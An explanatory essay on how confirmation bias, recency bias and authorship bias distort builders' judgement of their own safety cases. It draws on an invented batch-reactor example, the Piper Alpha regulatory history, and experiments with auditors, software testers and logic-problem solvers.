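# Reducing bias when the teams that built a system judge its safety case

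## Safety cases, the people who judge them, and two biases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies and public bodies write them for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, medical devices and oil platforms. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

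The people who built the system often write its safety case, and they are the first to judge it. They know the system best, but they also have the most to lose if the case is rejected, which can lead them to favour evidence that the system is safe. Like other people, they may also give too much weight to the evidence they saw last. Engineers and psychologists have proposed various procedures to correct these biases, some cheap and some very expensive, and it is not obvious which work.

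### What a safety case contains

In this invented example, a company makes resin in a batch reactor, a stirred steel vessel that workers fill, heat and empty for each batch. The reaction gives off heat, which a cooling jacket carries away. If the cooling fails, the mixture warms and the reaction speeds up, producing still more heat. This is called a runaway reaction. Gas and vapour build up, and the pressure climbs. To protect the vessel, which can withstand 6 bar, the designers fit a pressure-relief system made up of a thin metal disc that bursts at 3 bar and a vent pipe behind it that leads to a catch tank. They must now show that this system copes with a runaway.

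Their safety case starts with the claim that the relief system keeps the vessel below 6 bar in every credible runaway. The context specifies which vessel and recipe the claim covers, how full the vessel is, and which faults count as credible (lost cooling, a stopped stirrer, a double dose of catalyst). Context matters because removing a fault from that list, such as the double dose, would make the claim much easier to support.

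The evidence consists of laboratory measurements of heat and gas, a vent-size calculation and some small-scale runaway tests. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. The measurements show how fast a runaway makes gas, the calculation turns that rate into a width for the vent pipe, and the tests check the calculation. Any of these steps can be wrong. For example, if the designers assume that only gas leaves the vessel but the mixture froths, the vent will relieve the pressure more slowly than they expect.

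Hawkins works through a similar case for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump "is adequately safe for routine use", and separate context notes define "pump", "routine use" and "adequately safe". The argument then splits into one claim for each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Hawkins also separates two kinds of reasoning that authors tend to mix. For the reactor, the reasons why the pressure stays low would form the risk argument, and the reasons to trust the test rig would form the confidence argument.

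Safety case arguments are mostly inductive, so good evidence makes their conclusions probable but never certain. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work from the 1950s underlies the usual notations for safety cases, therefore included exceptions to the claim ("rebuttals") in his model of argument, but a designer can easily leave them out.

### Who writes it and who judges it

British offshore operators must write their own safety cases because of the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the platform's gas compression module started a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry. According to Hansard (1990), the record of debates in Parliament, the energy secretary John Wakeham told the House of Commons that government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults, but had not done enough to audit how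 Occidental, the operator, managed safety. Summarizing Cullen, Wakeham said that Occidental's senior managers "were too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained".

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulation should oblige each operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. This would give the job to the same companies whose managers had been too easily satisfied. Barrell, who ran the new offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explained the reasoning in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992). Only operators can put effective safety management into practice on their own platforms, he argued, so they must be responsible for it. He also argued that writing the case would teach them things about their own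 risks that they would not learn if an inspector did the analysis.

Cullen's scheme also required the regulator to accept the case. At the time, onshore chemical plants only had to give HSE certain information, but an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. Barrell thought it inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then not say whether it had succeeded. From the end of November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation on the UK continental shelf without an accepted case. Expectations onshore have since moved in the same direction. Under HSE's *Safety report assessment technical criteria*, operators of major-hazard sites should demonstrate how their measures will prevent foreseeable failures that could lead to major accidents. If the resin plant held enough hazardous material to come under those rules, its designers would have to meet that standard.

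Several people judge the reactor's safety case before anyone runs a batch:

- The authors judge it first, often without noticing, each time they decide that a test is good enough to cite.
- Colleagues come next, perhaps from another project or from the company's safety department. They know the chemistry, but they share an employer with the authors and sometimes a deadline.
- Independent assessors come from outside the building team. How far outside varies. Offshore, the "independent competent persons" who take part in verification have no duties of their own under the 2005 regulations, according to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*. The operator or owner has the duty to run the verification scheme.
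- The regulator judges last and can refuse. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, treats this power as essential but warns that acceptance turns into a rubber stamp unless the regulator has real expertise; his cautionary example is the British Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006, whose safety case no external regulator had examined.

Having a series of judges gives less protection than it seems to, because each one works mainly from what the earlier ones passed on. The regulator can criticise the tests in the reactor's safety case, but will find it much harder to notice a test that the designers never ran.

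### Confirmation bias and recency bias

Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or wants to be true. At the reactor, it starts with the choice of tests. The designers could simulate a loss of cooling in a half-full vessel, which their calculation already shows the vent can handle, or a double dose of catalyst with the stirrer stopped, where they are much less sure. If they choose the first test because they expect it to pass, they will learn almost nothing from the result, even though the pass is genuine.

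An example with invented numbers shows how little passing the gentle test should raise the designers' confidence. Suppose they begin 70 per cent sure that the relief system is adequate. An adequate system would pass the gentle test 99 times in 100, and an inadequate one 90 times in 100. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of adequacy by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which raises their confidence from 70 to 72 per cent. An adequate system would pass the harsh test 90 times in 100, and an inadequate one only 20 times in 100. A pass on that test multiplies the odds by 4.5 and raises their confidence from 70 to 91 per cent. Passing ten different, fully independent gentle tests would raise it to only about 86 per cent, even though ten passes look better than one in a written safety case.

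The bias can continue after testing, when the team interprets the results. Suppose one pressure trace shows a brief spike above 6 bar, and the team blames a faulty sensor. They may be right, but nobody checks the sensor when the trace looks good. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from SCSC, a British professional network for safety-critical systems, calls this uneven scrutiny "disconfirmation bias", though it fits within the broader definition above. The guidance also stresses that such biases are unintentional, so they don't include knowingly hiding a bad result.

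Critics and practitioners dispute whether this bias comes more from the people or from the format. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, objects that a document meant to show safety invites the bias. Hawkins points out that a team faces more pressure to show that the system is safe if it writes the case after finishing the design. Not every missed warning is a case of bias, though, and better reasoning alone would not prevent them all. In a speech reported by Energy Voice, Cullen described accidents before which people had treated danger signs as commonplace or mistaken them for harmless. He blamed poor safety awareness and failures to give safety priority and to make someone responsible for resolving problems.

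Recency bias means giving the latest evidence more weight than it would get if it had come earlier. Suppose the reactor team simulates a loss of cooling in March, and the result, scaled up to the full vessel, peaks at 7 bar, which is over the limit. In September they repeat the test with the same recipe, fault and vent, and the peak is 4 bar. They then write in the safety case that the relief system passed its most recent test.

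The system did not change between March and September, so the September result deserves no extra weight for being later. Because the two results fall on either side of the limit, nobody yet knows what pressure the vessel would reach, and someone should find out why the tests disagree. If the designers had widened the vent in June, the September result would deserve more weight, because the March test would describe a relief system that no longer exists.

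Builders are tempted to give a good last test too much weight because it is both the newest result and the one they hoped for. When the last test is bad, the two biases act in opposite directions, and it is hard to predict which will have more effect. SCSC describes five biases, in a list it says is far from exhaustive, and does not include recency bias. It does include "conservatism bias", which is close to the reverse, and gives the example of authors who have spent months or years on a safety case and then dismiss new reports of failures in service.

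### How to tell whether a correction works

Debiasing is any procedure meant to reduce a systematic error of judgement, whether or not it succeeds. SCSC says that education and process can at least partly prevent cognitive bias, but it also cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that the best people can do is recognise situations in which they are likely to go wrong and try harder when the stakes are high. Whether a procedure works has to be measured, and some measurements are much stronger evidence than others. The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

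| What researchers observe | At the reactor | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements shift | The designers' confidence drops from 90 to 70 per cent | Whether 70 is nearer the truth |
| Evaluators list more doubts | They write down twelve objections where they used to write five | How many of the objections are sound |
| Evaluators catch more real flaws | They find that the vent calculation ignores froth | Whether anyone fixes it |
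| Fewer accidents follow | Fewer vessels burst at plants that use the procedure | Whether the procedure was the cause |

Shifts in judgement are the easiest effect to measure but also the easiest to misread, because lower confidence is more accurate only if the original confidence was too high. Suppose the designers of a hundred relief systems are each 90 per cent confident that their system is adequate. If 90 of the systems are adequate, the designers' confidence is right, and a procedure that lowers it to 70 per cent makes their judgement worse. If only 60 are adequate, the same procedure cuts the error from 30 percentage points to 10. A researcher who doesn't know how many of the systems are adequate cannot tell whether the procedure helped. An equal drop in confidence across all hundred designs also doesn't help anyone find the inadequate ones.

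Counting the real flaws that reviewers catch avoids much of this problem, provided that somebody knows where the flaws are. A researcher can plant known errors in a safety case and see how many the reviewers find. The researcher also needs to count false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every flaw.

The British offshore regime illustrates the different kinds of evidence and how easily one can be mistaken for another. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) assessed HSE's own regulations, and HSE hired Aberdeen University to run the opinion surveys, partly to bring in an independent element. Offshore workers returned 1,102 questionnaires, and some 72 per cent said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that risks were under control or falling. This result shows only a shift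 in judgement, and over one in five of the sample wrongly believed that HSE itself was responsible for producing the safety cases.

By March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and another 575 that might prevent it. These counts don't show how many of the issues were real flaws, but some plainly were. One platform operator replaced, or committed to replacing, six mooring lines, and the company behind one drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in the UK.

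In the evaluation, HSE predicted that expected deaths across thirteen installations would fall by about 70 per cent, from 4 a year to 1.19. It derived this prediction from risk figures that the operators' own staff and contractors had calculated, and assumed that the operators would complete all their planned repairs. The estimate of how well the regime was working therefore relied on the builders' judgement, which the regime was supposed to check. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the fall, and HSE acknowledged that commercial motives and other regulations had probably contributed to it.

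Actual accident counts are scarce because such accidents are rare. If a vessel of the reactor's type bursts once in 10,000 years of operation, an industry with 500 of them should expect one burst in twenty years, and nobody could measure an improvement from any procedure in that time. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, add that companies cannot share their data, controlled studies are lacking, and few managers would pay to do the same safety work twice for the sake of a comparison. They call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, and the main study they found rests entirely on published literature and interviews with practitioners.

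## How building a system changes the builders' judgement of it

Building a system can distort the builders' later judgement of it in at least four ways. They may want it to pass because they have argued for it or because a failure would embarrass them. Their pay or their ability to meet a deadline may depend on it passing. They may be attached to the design because it is their own. And they may look only for faults that their own assumptions allow for.

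At the resin reactor, all four causes would have the same visible result, because in each case the team would sign off a vent that is too narrow. They need different remedies, though. Paying the designers the same whatever the tests show would remove an incentive, but it would not teach them that the mixture froths.

### Wanting the system to pass

Some of the best evidence on motive comes from accounting, where companies hire the auditors who check their books. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 working auditors five short cases. In each case, a company wanted to use an accounting treatment that the rules neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbade. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the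 time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor.

That gap is modest, a little over a third of a standard deviation, but it appeared even though Moore and colleagues used an imaginary client and the auditors had nothing to gain. The auditors also had reason to be strict, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". The cases had no agreed answer, so the result doesn't show which group was nearer the truth.

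A second experiment did have a benchmark, though its 112 participants were paid volunteers, mostly in their twenties, and not auditors. In each group of four, two people played the buyer and seller of a company, and the other two played their agents. All four read the same facts. The agents first advised their clients on the price. Each agent then privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's true value, with a bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The panel of eight accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million, a gap of more than one standard deviation.

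Builders often work in the same order as these agents, arguing for the system first and judging it afterwards. Moore and colleagues offer two explanations for why the argument affects the later judgement. People more easily remember points for the side they have just argued, and they tend to bring their beliefs into line with what they have said in public. The experiment does not separate these explanations. If memory is the main cause, having the builders argue the opposite side might help. If they are changing their beliefs to match what they have said, it might help less, and it would be safer to have someone who has never argued for the system judge it.

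Asking builders to allow for their own bias is unlikely to be enough. The agents knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million, which together account for about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. In a third experiment with the same set-up, 57 per cent of agents bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25 per cent of the estimates were that close.

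Psychologists call a related tendency, thinking oneself less biased than other people, the "bias blind spot." *How to Minimize the Impact of Experts' Non-rational Beliefs on Their Judgments*, citing work by Pronin and colleagues and a survey of 403 experienced forensic examiners, argues that experts are especially prone to it and also tend to think their own field less vulnerable to bias than others. The agents in the price experiments made a slightly different mistake, since they did not compare themselves with anyone. But both mistakes make a builder's sincere assurance that she has corrected for her bias weak evidence that she has.

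### Pay and deadlines

Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents in their second experiment earned money. Some received a fixed $9, some a commission that depended on the price, and some could receive up to $10 of "future business" if the client chose to give it.

The type of pay changed what agents told their clients. About half of those on a fixed fee or a commission endorsed the client's valuation without reservation. Only 17 per cent of those hoping for future business did so, and most of the rest suggested a valuation even more favourable to the client. But the type of pay had no significant effect on agents' private estimates, which favoured their clients even when agents were on a fixed fee and gained nothing by siding with them.

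The results could mean that neutral pay would make builders report more honestly without changing what they believe, but the evidence that their beliefs would stay the same is weak. With only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on private beliefs. The sums were also only a few dollars, whereas a reactor designer may have a career at stake. Researchers in Gujarat later ran a much more realistic test by changing how working environmental auditors were paid.

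Deadlines are easier to study, and much of the research comes from software testing. A tester can check that a program does what its specification says, or try something the specification doesn't mention. If the specification says that a phone-number field accepts digits, typing digits is a confirmatory test. Typing the plus sign that begins an international number goes beyond the specification, and may be more likely to reveal a fault nobody planned for.

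*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combines an experiment at the University of Oulu in Finland with three replications. At Oulu, 43 master's students, most of them with almost no testing experience, designed tests for a music application. Half had 30 minutes and half had an hour. The experimenters listed 18 possible confirmatory tests and 50 that went beyond the specification, including some good ideas from the students in the second list. Every student whose work they could analyse covered a larger share of the confirmatory tests than of the tests that went beyond the specification. The effect was large (a correlation of about 0.6), even though the lecturers had taught and encouraged the students to look beyond the specification.

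Calling all of this bias is a little harsh, because a tester with half an hour should first check that the program does its basic job, and nobody can list every test that goes beyond a specification. But the students with a full hour had the same preference, and some of them finished early.

At Oulu, giving students less time made no detectable difference to their preference for confirmatory tests. When Salman and colleagues pooled all four experiments, however, they found that time pressure significantly increased this preference. The results differed between sites, and the researchers could not trace this to any particular feature of them.

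Other effects of deadlines are mixed. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, describes an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen in which people testing software by hand under time pressure were less effective overall but more efficient. In another, by Fehrenbacher and Smith, people choosing software under time pressure concentrated on broad topics, while people without it spent more effort on details. Those who had little time but had to write down their reasons searched for information best. In a third experiment, high time pressure made people less willing to continue a troubled project, so a deadline can sometimes stop builders from persisting with a bad design.

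For the reactor, the loss of detail is the bigger worry, because an unexpected froth would first show up as a detail in a test record. More time would help, and so would a reviewer whose schedule doesn't depend on the launch date. Training may help too. Calikli, in *Research 2.0*, a talk on confirmation bias in software engineering, reports that people trained in logical reasoning and hypothesis testing showed less confirmation bias. She also used developers' confirmation bias scores to predict which parts of a program were defective, and did so about as accurately as with measurements of the code and its revisions. This correlation doesn't show that training a developer would reduce defects.

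### Attachment to one's own work

People who review their own work usually differ from outside reviewers in many ways, including how much they know and what they stand to lose. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) kept the work and the reviewer the same and changed only who the reviewer thought had done it.

Researchers asked 237 people online to solve five logic problems and write down a reason for each answer. They then presented the problems again, each with an answer and a reason that supposedly came from another participant, and let people change their minds. For one problem, they showed each participant their own earlier answer and reason as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's own.

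About half of the participants (53 per cent) said afterwards that they had noticed the swap. Of the remaining 108 in the analysis, 56 per cent rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. People whose original answer was wrong rejected their argument more often (66 per cent) than people whose answer was right (41 per cent). The share of correct answers among the 108 rose from 41 to 62 per cent. In a second experiment with 174 people, 58 per cent of those who missed the swap rejected their own argument.

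This is stronger evidence than a shift in confidence, because logic problems have right answers and people caught real errors. Tougher scrutiny also had a drawback, since two in five of the people who had been right rejected a sound argument. Participants who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the swap, so the remaining group was weaker at logic than the whole sample. None of them was judging a machine that had taken years to design, and an engineer's attachment to such a machine could be far stronger.

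The swap changed the name on the argument, but it also gave each participant a different answer to defend, so she disagreed with the argument she was reading. Trouche and colleagues think this disagreement explains much of the effect, because people check an argument lightly when they already accept its conclusion, even if someone else wrote it. If they are right, a colleague who already believes the vent is wide enough would add little as a reviewer. The reviewer needs to doubt the conclusion, or at least have no settled view on it.

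Attachment can extend to a whole team. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, describe a general tendency for people to credit their own group's successes to skill and blame its failures on circumstances. One example would be the reactor team's readiness to blame the sensor for a bad pressure trace, which a reviewer from the same department might well share.

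### Knowing only the assumptions behind the design

The Oulu students had not built the music application and gained nothing if it passed, yet they mostly tested what the specification described. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* reports preliminary evidence that ChatGPT-4.0, a language model, does the same when it designs tests. The model may have learned this tendency from human writing in its training data. But both results suggest that working from a specification causes some confirmatory testing, and that outsiders given the same document would do it too.

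Even if the reactor's designers had plenty of time, earned a fixed salary and didn't care about the result, they could still miss the possibility of froth reaching the vent. Their calculation has no term for liquid, so repeating it would give the same answer. Their test may not reveal the problem either, because they may fill the vessel too low for froth to reach the vent.

Reiman and Rollenhagen give a general account of this problem, drawing on research in several industries. Assumptions direct people's attention to some things and away from others, so people tend to find what they were looking for. The most troublesome assumptions are those nobody recognises as assumptions, such as the belief in aviation that following the procedures guarantees safety. In Sweden, accident investigators in some industries, such as rail, tended to attribute accidents to individual error, while investigators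 in others paid more attention to working conditions. The review suggests that experience in one industry can reinforce an assumption instead of exposing it, but it does not measure how many hazards people miss because of their assumptions.

Another problem is what psychologists call the curse of knowledge. People who know something find it hard to judge a situation as someone without that knowledge would. Suppose the relief system works only if operators leave a certain valve open. A designer who knows this may think a vague operating instruction is perfectly clear because she fills in the missing step from memory. For the same reason, she may not notice that the argument in the safety case skips a step.

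Kennedy, in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, tested whether more effort reduces the curse of knowledge. She distinguished biases that come from too little effort from biases that come from the information people have or the way they use it. Having to justify a judgement to others makes people try harder, so she expected it to reduce only the first kind. Her experiments supported this. Having to justify their judgements did not reduce the curse of knowledge among MBA students or professional auditors, although it eliminated recency bias among the students.

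Kennedy's experiments concerned people who knew too much, but her reasoning also applies to designers who ignore froth because they know too little. These designers learn nothing new about the mixture from being pressed to justify a calculation. They need information that does not depend on their own assumptions, for example from a chemist who has seen a similar mixture froth or from another plant's accident report.

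### What builders know that outsiders miss

Builders can still have a part in judging their systems. The reactor's designers know which early tests went wrong, which valve stuck during commissioning and why they rejected a wider vent, and much of this is never included in the safety case.

Few studies have measured how much this knowledge is worth, and the closest evidence supports more than one explanation. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) examined nine tools widely used by psychiatrists and prison services to predict who will commit violence or other crimes. It compared studies in which a tool's designers took part with studies by independent researchers. The measure was the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not, so a higher figure means better prediction. The figure was 6.22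 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones.

Bias is the obvious explanation for the gap. Designers can earn money from manuals and training, and they gain recognition if their tool does well. None of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators disclosed that role as a conflict of interest. Earlier reviews disagreed about whether the gap existed, and two found none. Designers of such tools co-wrote one of those two and supervised the thesis behind the other, though Singh and colleagues object mainly to the reviews' statistics.

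Skill could also produce a gap, because designers may score people more accurately with their own tool or train others to do so. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a systematic review of similar instruments, notes that developers often take part in early studies because of their expertise, but warns that their involvement may inflate the results. The two groups of studies also differed. The designers contributed only 12 of the 104 samples, and two tools that made up about a third of the independent samples appeared in none of those 12.

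The gap would matter for a safety case even if skill explained all of it. A relief system that works well when its designers set it up may work less well when an ordinary night shift runs it, and the safety case has to cover the night shift. The designers' results, even if honestly reported, would then overstate how well the system works in ordinary use.

The builders' knowledge is most useful for finding flaws, so removing them from the review could leave more flaws unfound. As an invented example, suppose the reactor's safety case contains ten flaws. Seven are familiar, meaning the designers' assumptions allow for flaws of that kind, such as a slip in the vent calculation. The other three fall outside those assumptions, such as ignoring froth. Each time the designers review the case, they find half of the remaining familiar flaws and none of the others. Outsiders know the plant less well,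 so each of their reviews finds only a fifth of the remaining familiar flaws, but half of the others.

| Who carries out two reviews | Familiar flaws found (of 7) | Other flaws found (of 3) | Total found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers both times | 5.25 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Outsiders both times | 2.5 | 2.25 | 4.8 |
| Designers once, outsiders once | 4.2 | 1.5 | 5.7 |

With these numbers, replacing the designers with outsiders finds the fewest flaws, and using both finds the most. The designers will never find more than seven, however often they repeat their review. The totals count every flaw equally, which a plant manager should not do, because one missed flaw of the froth kind could burst the vessel. The ranking also depends on how well the outsiders know the plant. If each outside review found three-tenths of the familiar flaws instead of a fifth, two outside reviews would find more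 flaws than two by the designers, though one of each would still find the most.

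## Recency bias and the order in which evidence is seen

The resin reactor's designers have one good test result and one bad one. Unless the relief system changed between the tests, their confidence in it should not depend on which result came first. But in experiments with mixed evidence, people who see the good result last often end up more confident than people who see it first.

Recency bias is easier to detect than most biases because a researcher can show two groups the same evidence in different orders. If the groups draw different conclusions, at least one of them is wrong, and the researcher can tell this without knowing the right answer. Recency bias should also be easier to correct, because someone can choose the order in which evaluators see the evidence, or show them all of it at once.

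### The belief-adjustment model

Much of the research tests a model that the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in 1992. A person starts with a belief, moves it up or down when a piece of evidence arrives, and then treats the new belief as the starting point for the next piece:

new belief = old belief + weight × strength of evidence

For the reactor, belief runs from 0 (certain that the relief system is inadequate) to 1 (certain that it is adequate). The strength of a piece of evidence is positive for good news and negative for bad news. Its weight equals the old belief for bad news and one minus the old belief for good news. The more firmly someone believes the system is adequate, the more a piece of bad news lowers that belief and the less a piece of good news raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe this as a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence,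 Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

Suppose a designer starts at 0.5, and the two test results have strengths of +0.4 and −0.4.

| Order of results | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42 |
| Bad, then good | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

She ends up leaning towards whichever result came last. The gap of 0.16 is the product of the two strengths (0.4 × 0.4) and would be the same wherever she started. Results that conflict more sharply should therefore produce a larger order effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that found this pattern.

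When all the results point the same way, the model predicts no order effect. A good result of strength 0.4 removes 40 per cent of the remaining doubt, and removing 40 per cent and then 20 per cent leaves the same doubt as the reverse order.

In this model, order also matters more when results arrive in blocks. Two good results followed by two bad ones would take the designer from 0.5 to about 0.30, and the reverse order would take her to 0.70. If good and bad results alternated, she would finish at 0.39 if a good one came first and 0.61 if a bad one did, a gap roughly half as large. A safety case that puts all the successful tests in one chapter and all the problems in a later one would therefore distort her judgment more than one that mixes them.

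She could avoid the order effect by combining both results before adjusting her belief once. The results would cancel out, and her belief would stay at 0.5. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to do this only when the task was simple enough, because holding all the evidence in mind at once is hard. With enough complicated evidence, they expected people to update their beliefs after each piece, even if nobody asked them to.

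### Other reasons why order matters

A final judgement can lean towards the last result even if nobody gives that result too much weight. Hoffman, Kagel and Levin (2011), in *Simultaneous versus Sequential Information Processing*, asked 167 students to imagine they might have a genetic disorder and estimate the chance that they did. The chance before any test was 30 per cent. The test came back positive for 80 per cent of people with the disorder and 10 per cent of people without it. One laboratory reported a positive result and another a negative one, so the correct answer was 43.2 per cent.

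Students who received both results together gave an average estimate of 43.3 per cent. The average was 36.7 per cent among those who received the positive result first and 47.5 per cent among those who received the negative result first. These last two averages differed significantly from each other, but on the main statistical test neither differed significantly from the average of the group who saw the results together.

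Hoffman and colleagues attribute the gap to students responding too little to the first result. After a positive first test, the students' estimates should have risen from 30 per cent to 77 per cent, but they reached only about 61. After a negative one, they should have fallen to 9 per cent, but they barely moved. The students also responded too little to the second result. If this explanation is right, telling evaluators to discount the latest evidence would be a mistake, because they already give too little weight to all the evidence. It would be better to show them the results together.

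Evaluators may even have a good reason to consider order if someone with an interest in the outcome chose it. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) had participants judge whether five hidden sticks averaged longer or shorter than five inches. A contestant with a known incentive to argue for one side chose which stick to show first. About two-thirds of the 723 participants expected the contestant to lead with the strongest evidence. When the first stick only weakly supported the contestant's side, such as one slightly over five inches for "longer", these participants' belief moved toward the opposite side, to about 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The remaining third did not change their belief.

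If the reactor's designers open their safety case with a test on a half-full vessel, a reader might reasonably suspect that they have nothing better. That suspicion makes sense only because the designers chose the order. If someone else chooses the order, or draws lots for it, the reader can't infer anything from what comes first.

### How large the effect is among auditors

Auditors collect evidence piece by piece, and it is often mixed, so researchers have repeatedly tested the model on auditors. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, 1990) reports four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. In two of them, the evidence was all good or all bad, and its order made no significant difference. The other two used mixed evidence, in sets of two or four pieces. Order had a significant effect in both of these when auditors had to give a new judgement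 after each piece, but in only one when they gave a single judgement at the end.

*Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment* (Koch, Koehler and Yankova, 2016) gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in Germany read a case, based on a real audit, about a steel company in financial trouble. They estimated the chance that it would still be in business a year later, then received further evidence, half of it encouraging and half of it worrying.

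In the first experiment, 161 auditors with an average of 11 years' experience read the same four pieces of evidence in different orders and gave a new estimate after each piece. Those who read the encouraging pieces last raised their estimates by 8.4 percentage points, to 63 per cent, while those who read the worrying pieces last lowered theirs by 4.0 points, to 49 per cent. The order therefore made a difference of 12.4 points between the two groups' revisions and put their final estimates on opposite sides of 50 per cent.

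In the second experiment, 92 auditors read eight longer pieces of evidence and gave one estimate at the end. Their estimates rose by 0.8 points when the encouraging evidence came last and fell by 10.9 points when the worrying evidence came last. This gap of 11.7 points was similar to the one in the first experiment, so waiting until the end to give an estimate is not enough to prevent recency bias when the file is complicated. Waiting may still help, because the auditors also had more and longer evidence to read, which could have widened the gap.

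In *Time for an update* (2024), Schreiner and colleagues found that people shown a series of made-up research findings on the same question gave the most recent study more weight than the earlier ones. The reader of a safety case does something similar with a series of test reports.

### Effort, accountability and self-review

In Kennedy's experiments, having to justify their judgements eliminated MBA students' recency bias but not their curse of knowledge. She attributes recency bias to a trade-off in which people weigh the effort of thinking harder against gains such as accuracy, speed or a judgement they can defend. Accountability makes a defensible judgement more valuable, so people put in the effort to combine the evidence properly.

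Her professional auditors showed no recency bias in the first place, so the experiment could not test whether accountability removes it in professionals. She suspected that constantly having to justify themselves at work had already trained them out of it.

Another explanation, from Koch and colleagues, is that Kennedy's task may have been easy enough for auditors to take in all at once. This fits their own results better. Kennedy's auditors read eight items averaging 13 words each, with no background story. The auditors in the second German experiment read eight items averaging 73 words each, on top of a set of financial statements, and they showed clear recency even though they worked in the same kind of profession. A safety case is much longer than either set of materials, so the experience of being held to account at work is unlikely to protect its readers from recency bias.

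The German experiments also suggest that recency is not purely a matter of effort. In the second experiment, auditors who said they had thought harder showed somewhat less recency, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. In the first experiment, where auditors had to state a number after every piece of evidence, effort made no difference. This may be because committing to a number at each step leaves people less chance to go back and combine all the evidence, however hard they try. Project teams do something similar when they update a risk rating at every monthly meeting.

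Requiring people to document their judgement is another way to make them work harder. *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment* (Cushing and Ahlawat, 1996) studied this requirement, and Koch and colleagues count it among the research supporting the view that effort reduces recency. Builders already write a great deal when they prepare a safety case, but the writing would help with recency only if it made them return to the early evidence. A paragraph that defends the September test without mentioning the March one would not do that.

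Self-review has stronger support. *Eliminating recency with self-review* (Ashton and Kennedy, 2002) found recency bias when junior auditors judged whether a company would survive, and a simple self-review technique eliminated it. Auditors who reviewed their own judgements were also less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted those judgements. At the reactor, a designer could do this by listing every test in a fixed format, giving each a weight and a reason, and only then making an overall judgement.

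This is good news for builders, because they can review their own judgements without hiring anyone. However, the experiment measured how much judgements differed when the same evidence was seen in two orders. Removing that difference doesn't make the judgement accurate, since both orders can lead to the same wrong answer. If none of the tests filled the vessel high enough for froth to reach the vent, the designer could weigh them all perfectly and still approve a vent that is too narrow.

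### Whether experience or training helps

Evidence is mixed on whether experience reduces recency bias. In *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994), Messier and Tubbs found that more experienced auditors showed less recency. They also studied auditors reviewing a subordinate's judgement that already contained a recency effect, and found only weak support for their prediction that the benefit of experience would depend on the review. Koch and colleagues found no benefit from general audit experience. Experience in the steel industry did help, but only in the step-by-step experiment.

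Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision* that the order of evidence affected experienced tax professionals but what the client wanted did not, and that the reverse was true of inexperienced ones. If engineers are similar, replacing a junior reviewer with a senior one may reduce the influence of the desired answer but increase recency bias.

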